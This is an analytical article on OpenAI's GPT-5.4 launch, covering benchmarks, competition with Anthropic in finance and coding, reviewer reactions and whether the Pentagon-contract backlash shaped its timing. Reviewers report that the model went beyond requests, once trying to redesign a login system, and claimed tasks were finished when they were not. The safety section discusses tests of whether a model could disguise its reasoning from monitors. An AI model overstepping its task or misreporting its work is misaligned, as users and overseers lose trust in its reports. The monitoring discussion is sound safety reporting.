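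Developers could load a whole archive into GPT-5.4's million-token window, at double the usual rate, but could not rely on the model to find what was in it. In one test, the model must retrieve a particular passage from among eight similar ones hidden in a long text. GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% on texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, 57.5% on texts up to 512,000 and 36.6% on texts up to a million. In another test, which requires following links through a network, it scored 93.0% on inputs below 128,000 tokens and 21.4% on those above 256,000. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives that model's score on the million-token version of the hidden-passage test as 76%. The companies ran their tests separately, but the gap is large.

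For programmers, GPT-5.4 was about as good as GPT-5.3-Codex on the published tests. Willison wrote that GPT-5.4 beat the older model on all the relevant benchmarks, but it scored two points lower on Terminal-Bench.

### The overlap with Anthropic's business products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Excel the same day. The add-in puts ChatGPT in a panel beside a workbook, where it can build a financial model, trace an error through the formulas or test the effect of changing an assumption. It links its explanations to the cells it used and asks permission before editing the workbook. OpenAI also connected ChatGPT to more financial data providers, including Moody's, MSCI and Dow Jones Factiva (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations*, 2026).

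The Decoder reported that the add-in was initially available only in the US, Canada and Australia, to Business, Enterprise, Pro and Plus customers. OpenAI's page, which the company updated later, lists many more countries and plans. A Google Sheets version arrived in beta on 22 April, though some coverage described it as part of the launch.

Anthropic already sold most of this. Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2025) announced a product for financial analysts on 15 July 2025, with connections to FactSet, PitchBook, S&P Global and others. In October Anthropic began testing Claude for Excel, initially with 1,000 users. It also works in a sidebar and lets users click through to the cells it mentions. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* describes the test and lists new connections to Moody's, LSEG and MT Newswires, along with ready-made instructions for tasks such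 as valuing a company from its expected cash flows. In February 2026 Anthropic improved the Excel tool, let it draw on outside data providers and previewed a version for PowerPoint.

OpenAI's Excel add-in came a little over four months after Anthropic's, and the two shared several data providers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, wrote that the launch put OpenAI in more direct competition with Anthropic for business customers, a market she called Anthropic's stronghold. Willison also remarked on OpenAI's emphasis on spreadsheets and presentations, given Claude's recent focus on business.

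Anthropic remained ahead of OpenAI in finance that spring. In May, Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) called it the dominant AI provider there. In September, OpenAI introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for banks. Fortune's *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (2026) reported that it was available only to institutions OpenAI had approved.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing over coding agents. With both Codex and Claude Code, a programmer describes a change, and the agent reads, edits and runs the code. On 5 February, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 for these agents. Until then Anthropic had attracted most of the attention, according to Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026). With GPT-5.4, OpenAI combined its specialist coding model with its general model, so Codex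 users no longer had to choose between them. It also added a fast mode that produces text up to 1.5 times as quickly.

### How reviewers compared it with Claude and Gemini

Most reviewers thought GPT-5.4 was a clear improvement that brought OpenAI level with Anthropic, or close to it. They disagreed about which company's model was better.

The staff of Every, a company that reviews AI tools and makes its own software, tested GPT-5.4 for a week before the release. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) said that OpenAI had been falling behind in coding agents three months earlier and was now competitive again. The staff liked the model's thorough plans and its price, which was half that of Opus 4.6. Their main complaint was that it did more than they asked, once trying to redesign an entire login system. It also reported tasks as finished when they weren't. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, made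 GPT-5.4 his main coding model even though it had several times done a task wrongly and "lied about it". A colleague who normally used Claude Code began using GPT-5.4 every day but would not call it the best model available.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had repeatedly given up on OpenAI's agents because they failed at routine jobs such as managing file versions. In Interconnects' *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex*, he wrote that these problems were gone. He found GPT-5.4 faster than Claude and better at following exact instructions, while Claude was better at working out what he meant. He reached his usage limits on Claude but never on Codex, though he paid twice as much for ChatGPT ($200 a month, compared with $100 for Claude). Although GPT-5.4 had most of the advantages on paper, he still opened Claude first each morning because he enjoyed it more.

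The users whose reactions thezvi collected were split on the same point: some said GPT-5.4 understood their intentions well, and others said it took every request too literally. Many who had disliked GPT-5.2's writing and personality praised GPT-5.4's. Several thought Claude still designed better-looking web pages. In a poll of thezvi's readers, 40% of those who now preferred GPT for coding said they were switching to it because of GPT-5.4. Fewer were switching for other work. As thezvi acknowledged, these readers probably already leaned towards Anthropic. They also follow AI far more closely than most ChatGPT users.

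Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in tests than in these personal accounts. *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports that it scored 57.2 on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 57 for GPT-5.4 and 53 for Opus 4.6. The tests cost $892 to run on Gemini, less than a third of what they cost on GPT-5.4. (The article attributes the score of 57 to GPT-5.4 Pro, but the cost it gives matches thezvi's figure for the standard model, and Pro would have cost far more.) Even so, thezvi rarely bothered with Gemini and recommended trying GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 side by side. The index measures how often a model gets a set of problems right, while the reviewers also cared about how pleasant and predictable a model was to work with for hours.

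### The safety material

OpenAI published a long safety report with the model, and some coverage emphasised it, including Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. The report's new material was mostly about hacking and about monitoring the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.4 as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines such a model as one that could remove the obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.4 could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed all its warning thresholds. It also added monitoring, checked who could use the riskier abilities and blocked some requests. GPT-5.3-Codex, which already had the same rating, succeeded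 in 80% of simulated attack scenarios, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4.

The other main item was a test of whether a model can control its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons. Developers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, but that would stop working if a model learned to disguise its reasoning. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. When its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 0.3% of the time. OpenAI considered this reassuring, because a model that can't change its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it.

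That is reasonable but indirect evidence, because the test measures how well the model follows odd instructions, not whether it tries to deceive. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning during training. Such grading can teach a model to hide its reasoning, but OpenAI found no clear sign of harm.

These measures dealt with criminals and with a model that misbehaved. They did not answer critics of the Pentagon deal, who were worried about what the government might do with a model that worked as intended. OpenAI did not mention the contract in its announcement. It also did not explain how the safeguards it was relying on would work on classified networks, or say whether the Pentagon would get GPT-5.4.

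### What people who had left were offered

Developers had the most reason to return to OpenAI, because they could get a model comparable to Opus 4.6, with computer use included, for half the price per token. A company that had moved its analysts to Claude could now get similar spreadsheet tools from OpenAI, although Anthropic's were more established.

Someone who had cancelled a Plus plan would have to start paying again to use GPT-5.4 Thinking. Most reviewers found it more pleasant than GPT-5.2 and better at research, but it had no more room than GPT-5.2 for long documents. People who had used ChatGPT for free had no access to GPT-5.4 until the mini version came out twelve days later. Claude's free plan included Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and let users create files and connect to other services.

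People who had left because of surveillance or autonomous weapons got no new commitment on either. The two sentences OpenAI had published on 2 March were still its only public changes to the contract's text.

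## How did commentators explain the timing?

OpenAI did not explain why it released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, and nobody who knew how the company chose the date appears to have discussed it publicly. Commentators inferred a motive from the order of events, the product or OpenAI's earlier releases. Some thought OpenAI was trying to repair the damage from the Pentagon deal. Others thought it was competing with Anthropic for business customers, and others that it now releases models often as a matter of policy. Many reporters simply mentioned the dispute and the release together.

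### What OpenAI said

Before the launch, OpenAI's main public comment on the date was a post on X on Tuesday 3 March that read "5.4 sooner than you Think" (reproduced in Gülen, 2026). The capital T was presumably a play on the name GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI posted it barely an hour after announcing GPT-5.3 Instant, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The wording suggests that the model would arrive earlier than people expected, but not necessarily earlier than OpenAI had planned.

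Altman's launch posts, which thezvi collected in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, described the model's features but didn't mention the timing. On 7 March, Altman added that GPT-5.4 was his favourite model to talk to and that OpenAI had "missed the mark on model personality for awhile". He had a reason to mention personality, because OpenAI had unhappy users to win back even before the Pentagon deal. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says GPT-5.4 is his 'favorite model to talk to'*, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model whose manner many users preferred, on 13 February, and some of those users were campaigning to get it back.

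OpenAI's explanation of the model's number helps to account for two releases in one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* reported that there had never been a GPT-5.3 Thinking, only the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it jumped to 5.4 because that model's coding abilities had been added, and to make it easier to choose a model in Codex. It also said that Instant and Thinking models would continue to develop at different speeds. If the two lines have separate schedules, their releases will sometimes fall close together. But this doesn't explain the choice of week, and *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* noted that OpenAI "offered no explanation" for the two-day gap.

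Altman was talking about the rush to sign the contract when he admitted that OpenAI had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026), so his admission is not evidence about the model. He had also spent part of the previous weekend answering questions about the contract on X, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

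### Damage control

On launch day, Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI was "looking to course-correct and win back the public" with GPT-5.4, and its headline described the company as "in Desperate Need of a Win". Its evidence for this motive was the order of events and a report that ChatGPT had lost 1.5 million users. Kotak Neo had given that figure as the number of people who had joined the QuitGPT campaign, which is closer to what the organisers were counting. Gizmodo cited nobody inside OpenAI. Most of its article described features for office work and software agents, without explaining why these would appeal to people angry about the Pentagon contract.

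Landes went further in *GPT-5.4 Breaks New Ground*, a Gadget Review article. He wrote "The timing isn't coincidental" under a statement that the backlash "forces OpenAI to accelerate innovation cycles". He cited no source for this. In the text he described 2.5 million people as "pledging to switch platforms", but the summary at the top of the article has "2.5 million user defections". The article also treats GPT-5.4 as unreleased but includes the 83% GDPval score that OpenAI published at the launch, so somebody probably updated only part of it.

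Landes's second reason was that Anthropic and Google kept matching OpenAI's context windows. But OpenAI seems to have been the one catching up. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information had reported before the launch that GPT-5.4's million-token window would bring OpenAI level with rivals that already had one.

The circumstances support the damage control reading better than either article does. Altman had defended the contract all weekend and rewritten part of it on Monday, so OpenAI had a reason to want different headlines, and it controlled the timing of its announcements. On Tuesday it launched one model and almost immediately advertised another. Companies usually want reporters to concentrate on the product they have just launched, but this teaser drew attention away from it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.4 reportedly brings a million-token context window* even suggested that GPT-5.4 could be the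 leap forward that GPT-5.3 Instant "wasn't".

This shows only that OpenAI had a motive and an opportunity. The teaser came less than four days after the deal, far too soon for OpenAI to have built the model in response to the backlash. At most, the backlash could have affected the release date or promotion of a nearly finished model.

On 7 March, a blogger, stephenvantran (2026), suggested that OpenAI had a more aggressive motive for the timing. He called the timing "surgical" because Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon contract. In his view, OpenAI wanted to establish itself in investment banks, consultancies and the finance departments of large companies before Anthropic finished its own push into that market. This motive fits the product better than a wish to placate the public. But Anthropic was already selling similar tools, and the blogger's only evidence that OpenAI chose the moment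 was again the order of events.

If OpenAI hoped to change the subject, it didn't succeed everywhere. The Release Notes, a newsletter, reported that its writer had seen no mention of the launch in any of their Slack channels, and said a comparable release six months earlier would have "set the internet on fire". The writer had cancelled ChatGPT a few weeks before because Claude and Gemini had replaced it, not in protest. One person's contacts are a tiny sample, and a lack of attention doesn't rule out that OpenAI was seeking publicity.

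No prominent commentator appears to have argued directly against the damage control reading, but some who knew the Pentagon story well didn't use that explanation. thezvi, who had examined the contract in detail, judged GPT-5.4 on its merits in a very long review and never suggested that OpenAI had released it to distract anyone. Nolan, who covered the contract for Fortune, didn't mention it in her report on the launch. These omissions are weak evidence, because a product review or a news story doesn't have to discuss motives, but they show that the link was not obvious to everyone who followed both stories.

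### Competition for business customers

The headline of Nolan's report called GPT-5.4 "a direct shot at Anthropic", which implies intent, but in the article she wrote only that the two companies were now competing more directly. Her evidence was a comparison with Anthropic's finance products of July 2025, which places the start of the competition more than seven months before the Pentagon deal. Fortune covered the dispute in separate articles that day, including one on whether Anthropic's investors could end the standoff.

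Nolan focused on a different group of investors, shareholders in financial data companies. She thought the launch could worry them because Anthropic's plug-ins for Cowork, its agent for office work, had set off a broad fall in software shares earlier in the year.

Willison was more cautious. He remarked on the overlap with Claude's business products but made no claim about the date.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 aims to close Anthropic enterprise gap* describes the launch as, on the surface, an attempt to close the "buzz gap" with Anthropic, and says it "sounds a lot like" a launch of Claude Cowork or Claude Code. The firm saw it as the latest of several OpenAI products for companies, after Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents. The publication Every likewise thought the bigger story was a run of coding releases that included the Codex desktop app and GPT-5.3-Codex.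 A series of related products is better evidence of a strategy than one launch, because OpenAI could not have started the series in response to the events of 27 February.

On 4 March, the newsletter writer Nate (2026) treated leaks about GPT-5.4 as a minor part of a contest over business data. He argued that the first company whose AI could make sense of a large firm's information would gain a lead that competitors couldn't assess. That would give OpenAI a reason to hurry regardless of the boycott.

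The revenue figures in eMarketer's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sharpens enterprise AI race* also suggest that OpenAI had reason to worry before the dispute. OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly, recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion in February, up 17% since the end of 2025. Anthropic's had passed $19 billion, double its level at the end of 2025 and 36% higher than two weeks earlier. These figures imply that Anthropic had added about $4.5 billion before those two weeks began, rising from about $9.5 billion to $14 billion, while OpenAI had added only $3.6 billion or so by February. eMarketer attributed Claude's growing market share to the Pentagon backlash, but the backlash can't explain revenue growth in January and most of February.

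The best evidence from inside OpenAI is what Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told a company-wide meeting after the release, apparently the following week. The Wall Street Journal obtained her remarks. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, Simo called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call", said that OpenAI was acting "as if it's a code red" and told staff it could not be "distracted by side quests". She wanted the company to "nail productivity", particularly for business customers.

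Simo, a senior executive, named Anthropic as the problem and business products as the answer. However, she was announcing future changes, and Quartz, not Simo, listed GPT-5.4 as part of the effort. Her published remarks don't address the choice of 5 March. People who had worked at OpenAI also told the Journal about a period of strategic confusion, when computing power moved unpredictably between teams. That doesn't sound like a company that times its launches perfectly, though one executive can pick a launch date quickly.

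Gizmodo's launch report had emphasised winning back the public, but after the Journal's story, in an article later in March, it connected GPT-5.4's coding and agent features with OpenAI's turn towards business. In his newsletter of 22 March, the technology analyst Evans (2026) also attributed the new strategy to "massive enthusiasm for Anthropic's coding tools". Under the heading "OpenAI re-re-refocuses", he wrote that it was still unclear what the right user experience was or what competitive advantage OpenAI could have.

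### A faster release schedule

Some commentators thought the pace of OpenAI's releases mattered more than this particular date. On 3 March, after seeing GPT-5.4's name in an error message, Noles (2026) joked in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* that OpenAI "might be speedrunning straight to 5.4". On launch day, The Next Web took the release of two significant models in under a week, with another already hinted at, as a sign that OpenAI was betting that "staying visible in the news cycle" was as important as any single improvement. The article also mentioned the cancellations over the Pentagon deal, but did not offer them as the reason.

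The Information explained the pace differently. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI was releasing models more often to keep expectations in check. The excitement before GPT-5 had set a nearly impossible standard, and OpenAI's user growth had recently fallen short of its internal projections. Smaller, more frequent updates give people less time to build up hopes for each one.

This is the only published explanation that may come from someone with inside knowledge. Palazzolo's report in The Information relied on a person with knowledge of GPT-5.4 for the model's features and for word that it was coming soon. The Decoder did not say who had explained the release schedule, so the explanation could be from the same person or the reporter's own analysis.

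The two motives don't fit together well, because staying in the news calls for promoting every release heavily, while lowering expectations calls for promoting each one less. OpenAI's teaser fits the first motive better. The numbering is slight evidence against that motive, though, because GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 belonged to separate lines. heise online's *GPT-5.4* gives an ordinary reason for the Instant release: many users had found GPT-5.2 too wordy.

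### Reports that claimed no connection

Help Net Security wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 "in the midst of" controversies over its Pentagon contract, while users were reportedly leaving for Claude. The article drew no conclusion about OpenAI's reasons. Its headline mentioned competition "heating up", but the text said little about it beyond the departing users.

Several other outlets also discussed the launch alongside the Pentagon dispute. The Hans India's *OpenAI Teases GPT-5.4 Launch Amid User Backlash Over US Military AI Deal* described the period as turbulent for OpenAI. Francisco Ríos wrote in AI World on 6 March that the launch "lands in the middle of" a political dispute that readers could not ignore. heise online described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to outdo each other on benchmarks while Amodei argued with the Pentagon.

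A word such as "amid" is accurate here, but readers can easily take it to mean "because of". Kotak Neo had covered the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant alongside the same controversy two days earlier. The press would have covered almost anything OpenAI released that week in the same way, so the number of articles that mention both events is very weak evidence of the company's motives.

### What each explanation predicts

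| Explanation | Date | Product | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage control | OpenAI brought the launch or its publicity forward after 27 February | Improvements that ordinary users would notice, perhaps with new promises about military use | People who had left ChatGPT, including free users |
| Competition for business | OpenAI launched when the model was ready, after months of work on business tools | Office and coding features close to Anthropic's | Companies, developers and other paying users |
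| A faster release schedule | The gaps before and after GPT-5.4 are similar to those between other recent releases | A moderate improvement, with another soon after | Existing users and the press |
| Coincidence | OpenAI chose the date before 27 February and kept to it | Nothing designed in response to the dispute | Whoever OpenAI had already planned to serve |

The blogger suggested that OpenAI wanted to take advantage of a weakened Anthropic. That would also imply an earlier launch, but one aimed at Claude's business customers, especially defence contractors who feared they would have to stop using Claude.

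Most of these explanations are compatible. OpenAI could have built GPT-5.4 to compete with Anthropic and released it as part of a faster schedule, with the launch coinciding with the Pentagon dispute by chance. It could also have built the model for those reasons and then moved the launch forward by a few days because of the boycott. The product and its audience are therefore poor evidence of whether the release was damage control. OpenAI had settled most of both before the backlash began, and an embarrassed company might release whatever it had ready. A better test is whether OpenAI changed its launch plans after 27 February.

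## Did the backlash change the release date?

OpenAI had GPT-5.4 running before it announced the Pentagon contract, so it did not make the model in response to the backlash. It could still have brought the launch forward, or timed the publicity to draw attention away from the contract. The public evidence makes it unlikely that the launch moved by several weeks, but isn't enough to tell whether it moved by a week or why OpenAI posted its teaser when it did.

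"The backlash" here means the reaction that began on 28 February, over the contract. QuitGPT had been campaigning against OpenAI over political donations since the winter, but the dates below cannot show whether that earlier campaign affected the company's plans.

### GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's code

Codex's code is public, as are many of the changes that OpenAI's engineers propose to it. On 27 February, Curtis Hawthorne proposed a change that would let Codex send pictures to a model at full resolution. The first draft limited this to "GPT-5.4 or newer", as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the next day. Users posted screenshots, and within hours the text read "gpt-5.3-codex or newer". The newsletter Natural 20 counted seven force pushes over five hours. A force push replaces the earlier version of a change, so people who look at it later see only the new one.

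The launch made it very unlikely that the number was a copying mistake or a placeholder, two possibilities PiunikaWeb had acknowledged. On 5 March, OpenAI introduced full-resolution images of up to 10.24 million pixels, "starting with GPT-5.4". Hawthorne's draft had therefore linked the right model to the right feature six days before either was public.

Natural 20 called the edits a "fire drill", and OpenAI probably did want to hide the name. But the replacement text was also true, or became true. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.3-Codex with full-resolution images and published the score at the launch. OpenAI added the final version of the change to Codex on the afternoon of 3 March, and it keeps GPT-5.3-Codex as the oldest model allowed (Hawthorne, 2026, *Add under-development original-resolution view_image support*).

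None of these reports gives the hour of the first draft, so it may have come before or after OpenAI announced the contract that night. The order hardly matters, because deletions of ChatGPT jumped on the Saturday and Hawthorne must have started writing the code before proposing it.

Another leak came from an OpenAI employee known as Tibo, who works on Codex. Tibo posted a screenshot showing GPT-5.4 in the app's list of models, then deleted it, and later joked to Noles, "You saw nothing". Natural 20 dates the screenshot's posting to 3 March, but PiunikaWeb had already described it on 28 February.

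The second code change added a command to "toggle Fast mode for GPT-5.4", a feature that was also part of the launch. Natural 20 and the anonymous blogger Editor J (2026), in *OpenAI's Next Model GPT-5.4 Launch Imminent*, both date this change to 2 March. PiunikaWeb added the change to its article at 10:35 am Indian time on 2 March, which was 9:05 pm on Sunday 1 March in San Francisco. So OpenAI's engineers were preparing Codex for GPT-5.4 during the boycott's first weekend, though the work had begun earlier.

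The error message Noles saw on Monday evening suggests the preparations were nearly finished. It gave a model's internal label, which began "gpt-5.4-ab". Noles took "ab" to stand for an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares the results. If that is right, OpenAI was already trying GPT-5.4 on ordinary Codex customers three days before the release. Noles thought the answers had become faster and more thorough, but could not be certain which model produced them.

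### What the testers said

Every began its week of testing GPT-5.4 on about Thursday 26 February, the day before the Pentagon deal. Matt Shumer, another early tester, also reported using the model for a week, in a post that thezvi reproduced in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*.

The AI Daily Brief's *GPT 5.4 First Test Results* (2026) says that early testers had the model "for weeks". Of the posts it lists, only Claire Vo's has a description that gives a length of time, which is a week. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote of testing new models "in the last few weeks" but did not say which ones. A week is the safer figure, and it still means that outsiders had the model before the backlash.

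The model was not quite finished then. *We Stress-Tested GPT-5.4 Before Launch. Here's What Happened* (2026), by the coding-agent company Capy, reports that five Capy staff tested three pre-release versions in 65 sessions over two days. Capy doesn't give the dates. OpenAI was either still changing GPT-5.4 or choosing between versions of it, so it could have made small adjustments after 27 February, for instance to the model's tone. Nobody has reported any adjustment connected with the Pentagon.

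OpenAI's own account suggests a longer preparation. Its launch announcement said it had improved its safeguards "over recent months" while preparing GPT-5.4. The OpenAI system card likewise describes the protections against hacking as the product of an "intensive, months-long" effort. But OpenAI built many of those protections for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out only four weeks earlier, so these phrases are better evidence of when it developed the safeguards than of when it developed the model.

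The amount of testing is better evidence. Two outside organisations had examined near-final versions of the model. Irregular tested hacking ability, allowing up to 1,000 turns on each challenge, and Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage. OpenAI also reran a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 to estimate how often it would break the rules. The system card gives no dates for these tests, but OpenAI released the model less than six days after announcing the contract, and those days included a weekend. It could not have trained GPT-5.4 and arranged all these tests in that time.

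### The release calendar

The dates below come from OpenAI's developer *Changelog* (2026), its ChatGPT *Model Release Notes* (2026) and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The last column shows the number of days between releases of the main general-purpose models, excluding specialist, everyday chat and small models.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous main model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Thursday 7 August 2025 | – |
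| GPT-5.1 | Thursday 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | Thursday 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (coding) | Thursday 5 February 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (everyday chat) | Tuesday 3 March 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Thursday 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (small) | Tuesday 17 March 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Thursday 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | Thursday 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Thursday 3 September 2026 | 56 |

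The changelog gives the day a model became available to developers, which can be a day after its release in ChatGPT. This happened with GPT-5.5 and may have happened with GPT-5.1.

If anything, GPT-5.4 took longer than usual to arrive. It came 84 days after GPT-5.2, while the other five gaps average about 62 days. That makes it hard to believe that OpenAI moved the release forward by much. If it had planned to launch two weeks later, the gap would have been 98 days, equal to the longest in the table. A plan to launch four weeks later would have meant a gap of 112 days, longer than any of them.

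The result depends on what one counts as a main model. GPT-5.3-Codex was a coding model, but OpenAI described it as the first to combine the training methods of its coding and general models. If it counts, the gap before GPT-5.4 was 28 days, equal to the shortest in the table, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That earlier gap may not reflect an undisturbed schedule. GPT-5.2 came out in the same month as Altman's "code red", and Editor J wrote that the emergency led to rushed releases. If so, OpenAI had recently shown that it would hurry a model when it was worried about a competitor.

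Every main model in the table came out on a Thursday, apart perhaps from GPT-5.1. If OpenAI moved the launch forward, it therefore probably did so by a whole week or two, from 12 or 19 March to 5 March. That was the first Thursday after the contract, so a company in a hurry would have chosen it, but a company that had planned an early March launch all along could easily have chosen it too.

Editor J mentions that Altman had reportedly promised a model significantly better than GPT-5.2 in the first quarter of 2026. Editor J gives no source and was unsure whether Altman meant GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. If he meant GPT-5.4, it was due by 31 March, so OpenAI could have brought the release forward by at most 26 days, unless it had already expected to miss the deadline.

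### The plan for monthly updates

A faster schedule would make an early March release unremarkable. Reports of a faster schedule go back to Palazzolo's article in The Information. Natural 20 discussed that article on 4 March and wrote that OpenAI now released a new version "pretty much once a month" and was "confirming this is deliberate", but it named nobody at the company. The Decoder's summary of The Information's reporting mentioned only more frequent releases.

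According to its changelog, OpenAI added at least one new GPT-5 model to its API every month from August 2025 to April 2026, if coding and other variants are counted. In some months this was a version that ChatGPT or Codex users already had. The main models came much less often, both before and after March, so if OpenAI planned to release one every month, it never kept to that schedule.

The reason given for the monthly release plan, avoiding another disappointment like GPT-5, dates from August 2025 and is unrelated to the Pentagon. The plan would explain why OpenAI had something to release in March, but not why GPT-5.4 came two days after another model.

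### Two models in three days

On Tuesday 3 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and posted its "sooner than you Think" teaser. GPT-5.4 followed two days later, by far the shortest gap in the table. The closest earlier case is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI introduced in November 2025, six days after GPT-5.1 reached developers.

GPT-5.3 Instant is in some ways more plausible as damage control than GPT-5.4. Everyone could use it, including people on the free plan, and OpenAI said that it improved tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. But its origins also predate the backlash. OpenAI had adjusted ChatGPT's default personality on 22 January and the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February. GPT-5.3 Instant followed three weeks later, and another tone update came on 16 March. These dates suggest that a team was working steadily through complaints about ChatGPT's manner.

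There are also signs that GPT-5.3 Instant was late. PiunikaWeb reported on 28 February that tests with some ChatGPT users had pointed to a GPT-5.3 release, but that a hinted Thursday launch "never came through". That Thursday can't have been later than 26 February, so the Pentagon backlash did not cause the delay. A release then would have come a full week before GPT-5.4. The evidence is thin, since it is one site's reading of some tests, but a delay would explain the two-day gap between the two releases without any change to GPT-5.4's date.

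The separate schedules for Instant and Thinking models could also explain the gap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant confirms that there was never a GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI could have spaced out the launches to get more attention for each, but customers would then have had to wait for a finished model.

OpenAI may instead have planned GPT-5.4 for 12 March and decided over the weekend to release it sooner because it wanted better news during the backlash. The most suggestive evidence is OpenAI's statement on the Tuesday, reported by PiunikaWeb, that it would bring improvements like those in GPT-5.3 Instant to the Thinking and Pro versions "in the coming weeks". Two days later it released new versions of both. If OpenAI wrote that statement before the weekend and didn't update it, the plan may have changed in between.

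The sentence also has ordinary explanations. OpenAI may have kept it vague to avoid revealing Thursday's launch, or may have meant later changes in tone. The teaser appeared about an hour after the announcement, and OpenAI could hardly have rescheduled a major launch in that time. Whoever approved the wording probably already knew, or could have found out, that GPT-5.4 was close to release.

### Signs of hurry

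A rushed launch might leave bugs and unfinished features, and GPT-5.4 had a few. Users could redirect the model mid-answer on the web and on Android phones, but not yet on iPhones. Hawthorne's image feature was still marked as under development when it was added to Codex two days before the launch. On 13 March, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images.

None of these is unusual for OpenAI. In September it fixed an image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after releasing them. That one was serious enough that OpenAI recommended affected customers repeat their tests. Companies also often release features on one kind of phone first.

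Other parts of the launch would have been hard to rearrange at short notice. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Excel on the same day, along with connections to several outside providers of financial data. It had testers preparing reviews, and the system card was ready. This suggests that OpenAI was already close to launching when the backlash began, although it could have finished the work early and kept it for a later date. OpenAI could plausibly have brought the launch forward by a week. A month seems less likely, because it would have meant giving outsiders the model on about 26 February for a release planned for early April.

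Outsiders' surprise is poor evidence of whether the backlash changed the date. Gülen reported that prediction markets gave a 55% chance of a release by April, so many people betting on the date expected a longer wait. They could see the leaks but didn't know OpenAI's schedule, so a release that came "sooner than you think" may still have matched the company's plan.

### The teaser

The claim that OpenAI timed only its publicity is the hardest to test, because OpenAI could have done so just by choosing to post a sentence on Tuesday 3 March, without changing the model or the launch date. OpenAI did have a reason to want different headlines.

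By then, however, people following OpenAI already knew about GPT-5.4, so a teaser revealed little. The name had appeared in two code changes, a screenshot and an error message, and the model was rumoured to have a context window of two million tokens, twice the real size. Everyone had also just received a new Instant model, so paying customers might have wondered what had happened to Thinking, and the teaser answered that question.

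PiunikaWeb reported that some users took the capital T in "Think" to mean "Today" or "Thursday". If it meant Thursday, OpenAI had settled the date by Tuesday afternoon, but it could still have changed the date in the three and a half days between the contract and that afternoon.

OpenAI may have gone ahead with the launch that week because it hoped to change the subject, or because the launch was already planned and it saw no reason to postpone it. A company that cared mainly about publicity might have waited for a calmer week, since a launch during a scandal risks having its coverage mixed up with the scandal, as happened here.

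### Evidence that could settle it

Outside testers may have the evidence that is easiest to obtain. Every and Capy published their reviews on launch day, and Epoch AI had early access for its mathematics tests. Companies that share an unreleased product usually tell reviewers when they may publish. If OpenAI told any of the testers before the evening of 27 February that they could publish on 5 March, the backlash did not move the launch. The launch did move if OpenAI first gave them a later date, such as 12 March, and changed it to 5 March over the weekend. No tester appears to have published such a message.

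OpenAI's internal launch plan as of 26 February would show the same thing, as would its agreements with the companies that supplied financial data, if they included a start date. OpenAI's safety advisory group had to judge the protections against hacking sufficient, and the date it did so would show when GPT-5.4 was first ready to launch. If that was only on 4 March, OpenAI could not have launched much earlier and may have been rushing. If it was in mid-February, the model was already ready and OpenAI was waiting for a launch slot.

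Evidence that OpenAI changed the release date would not be enough to show that the boycott was the cause, because the company was also worried about Anthropic's growth in the same weeks. Showing that would require messages in which managers gave their reasons. To tell whether the boycott prompted the teaser, we would likewise need the conversation among the people who wrote and approved it, and to know whether they had planned the post before the contract became a problem.

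## Did users come back after the release?

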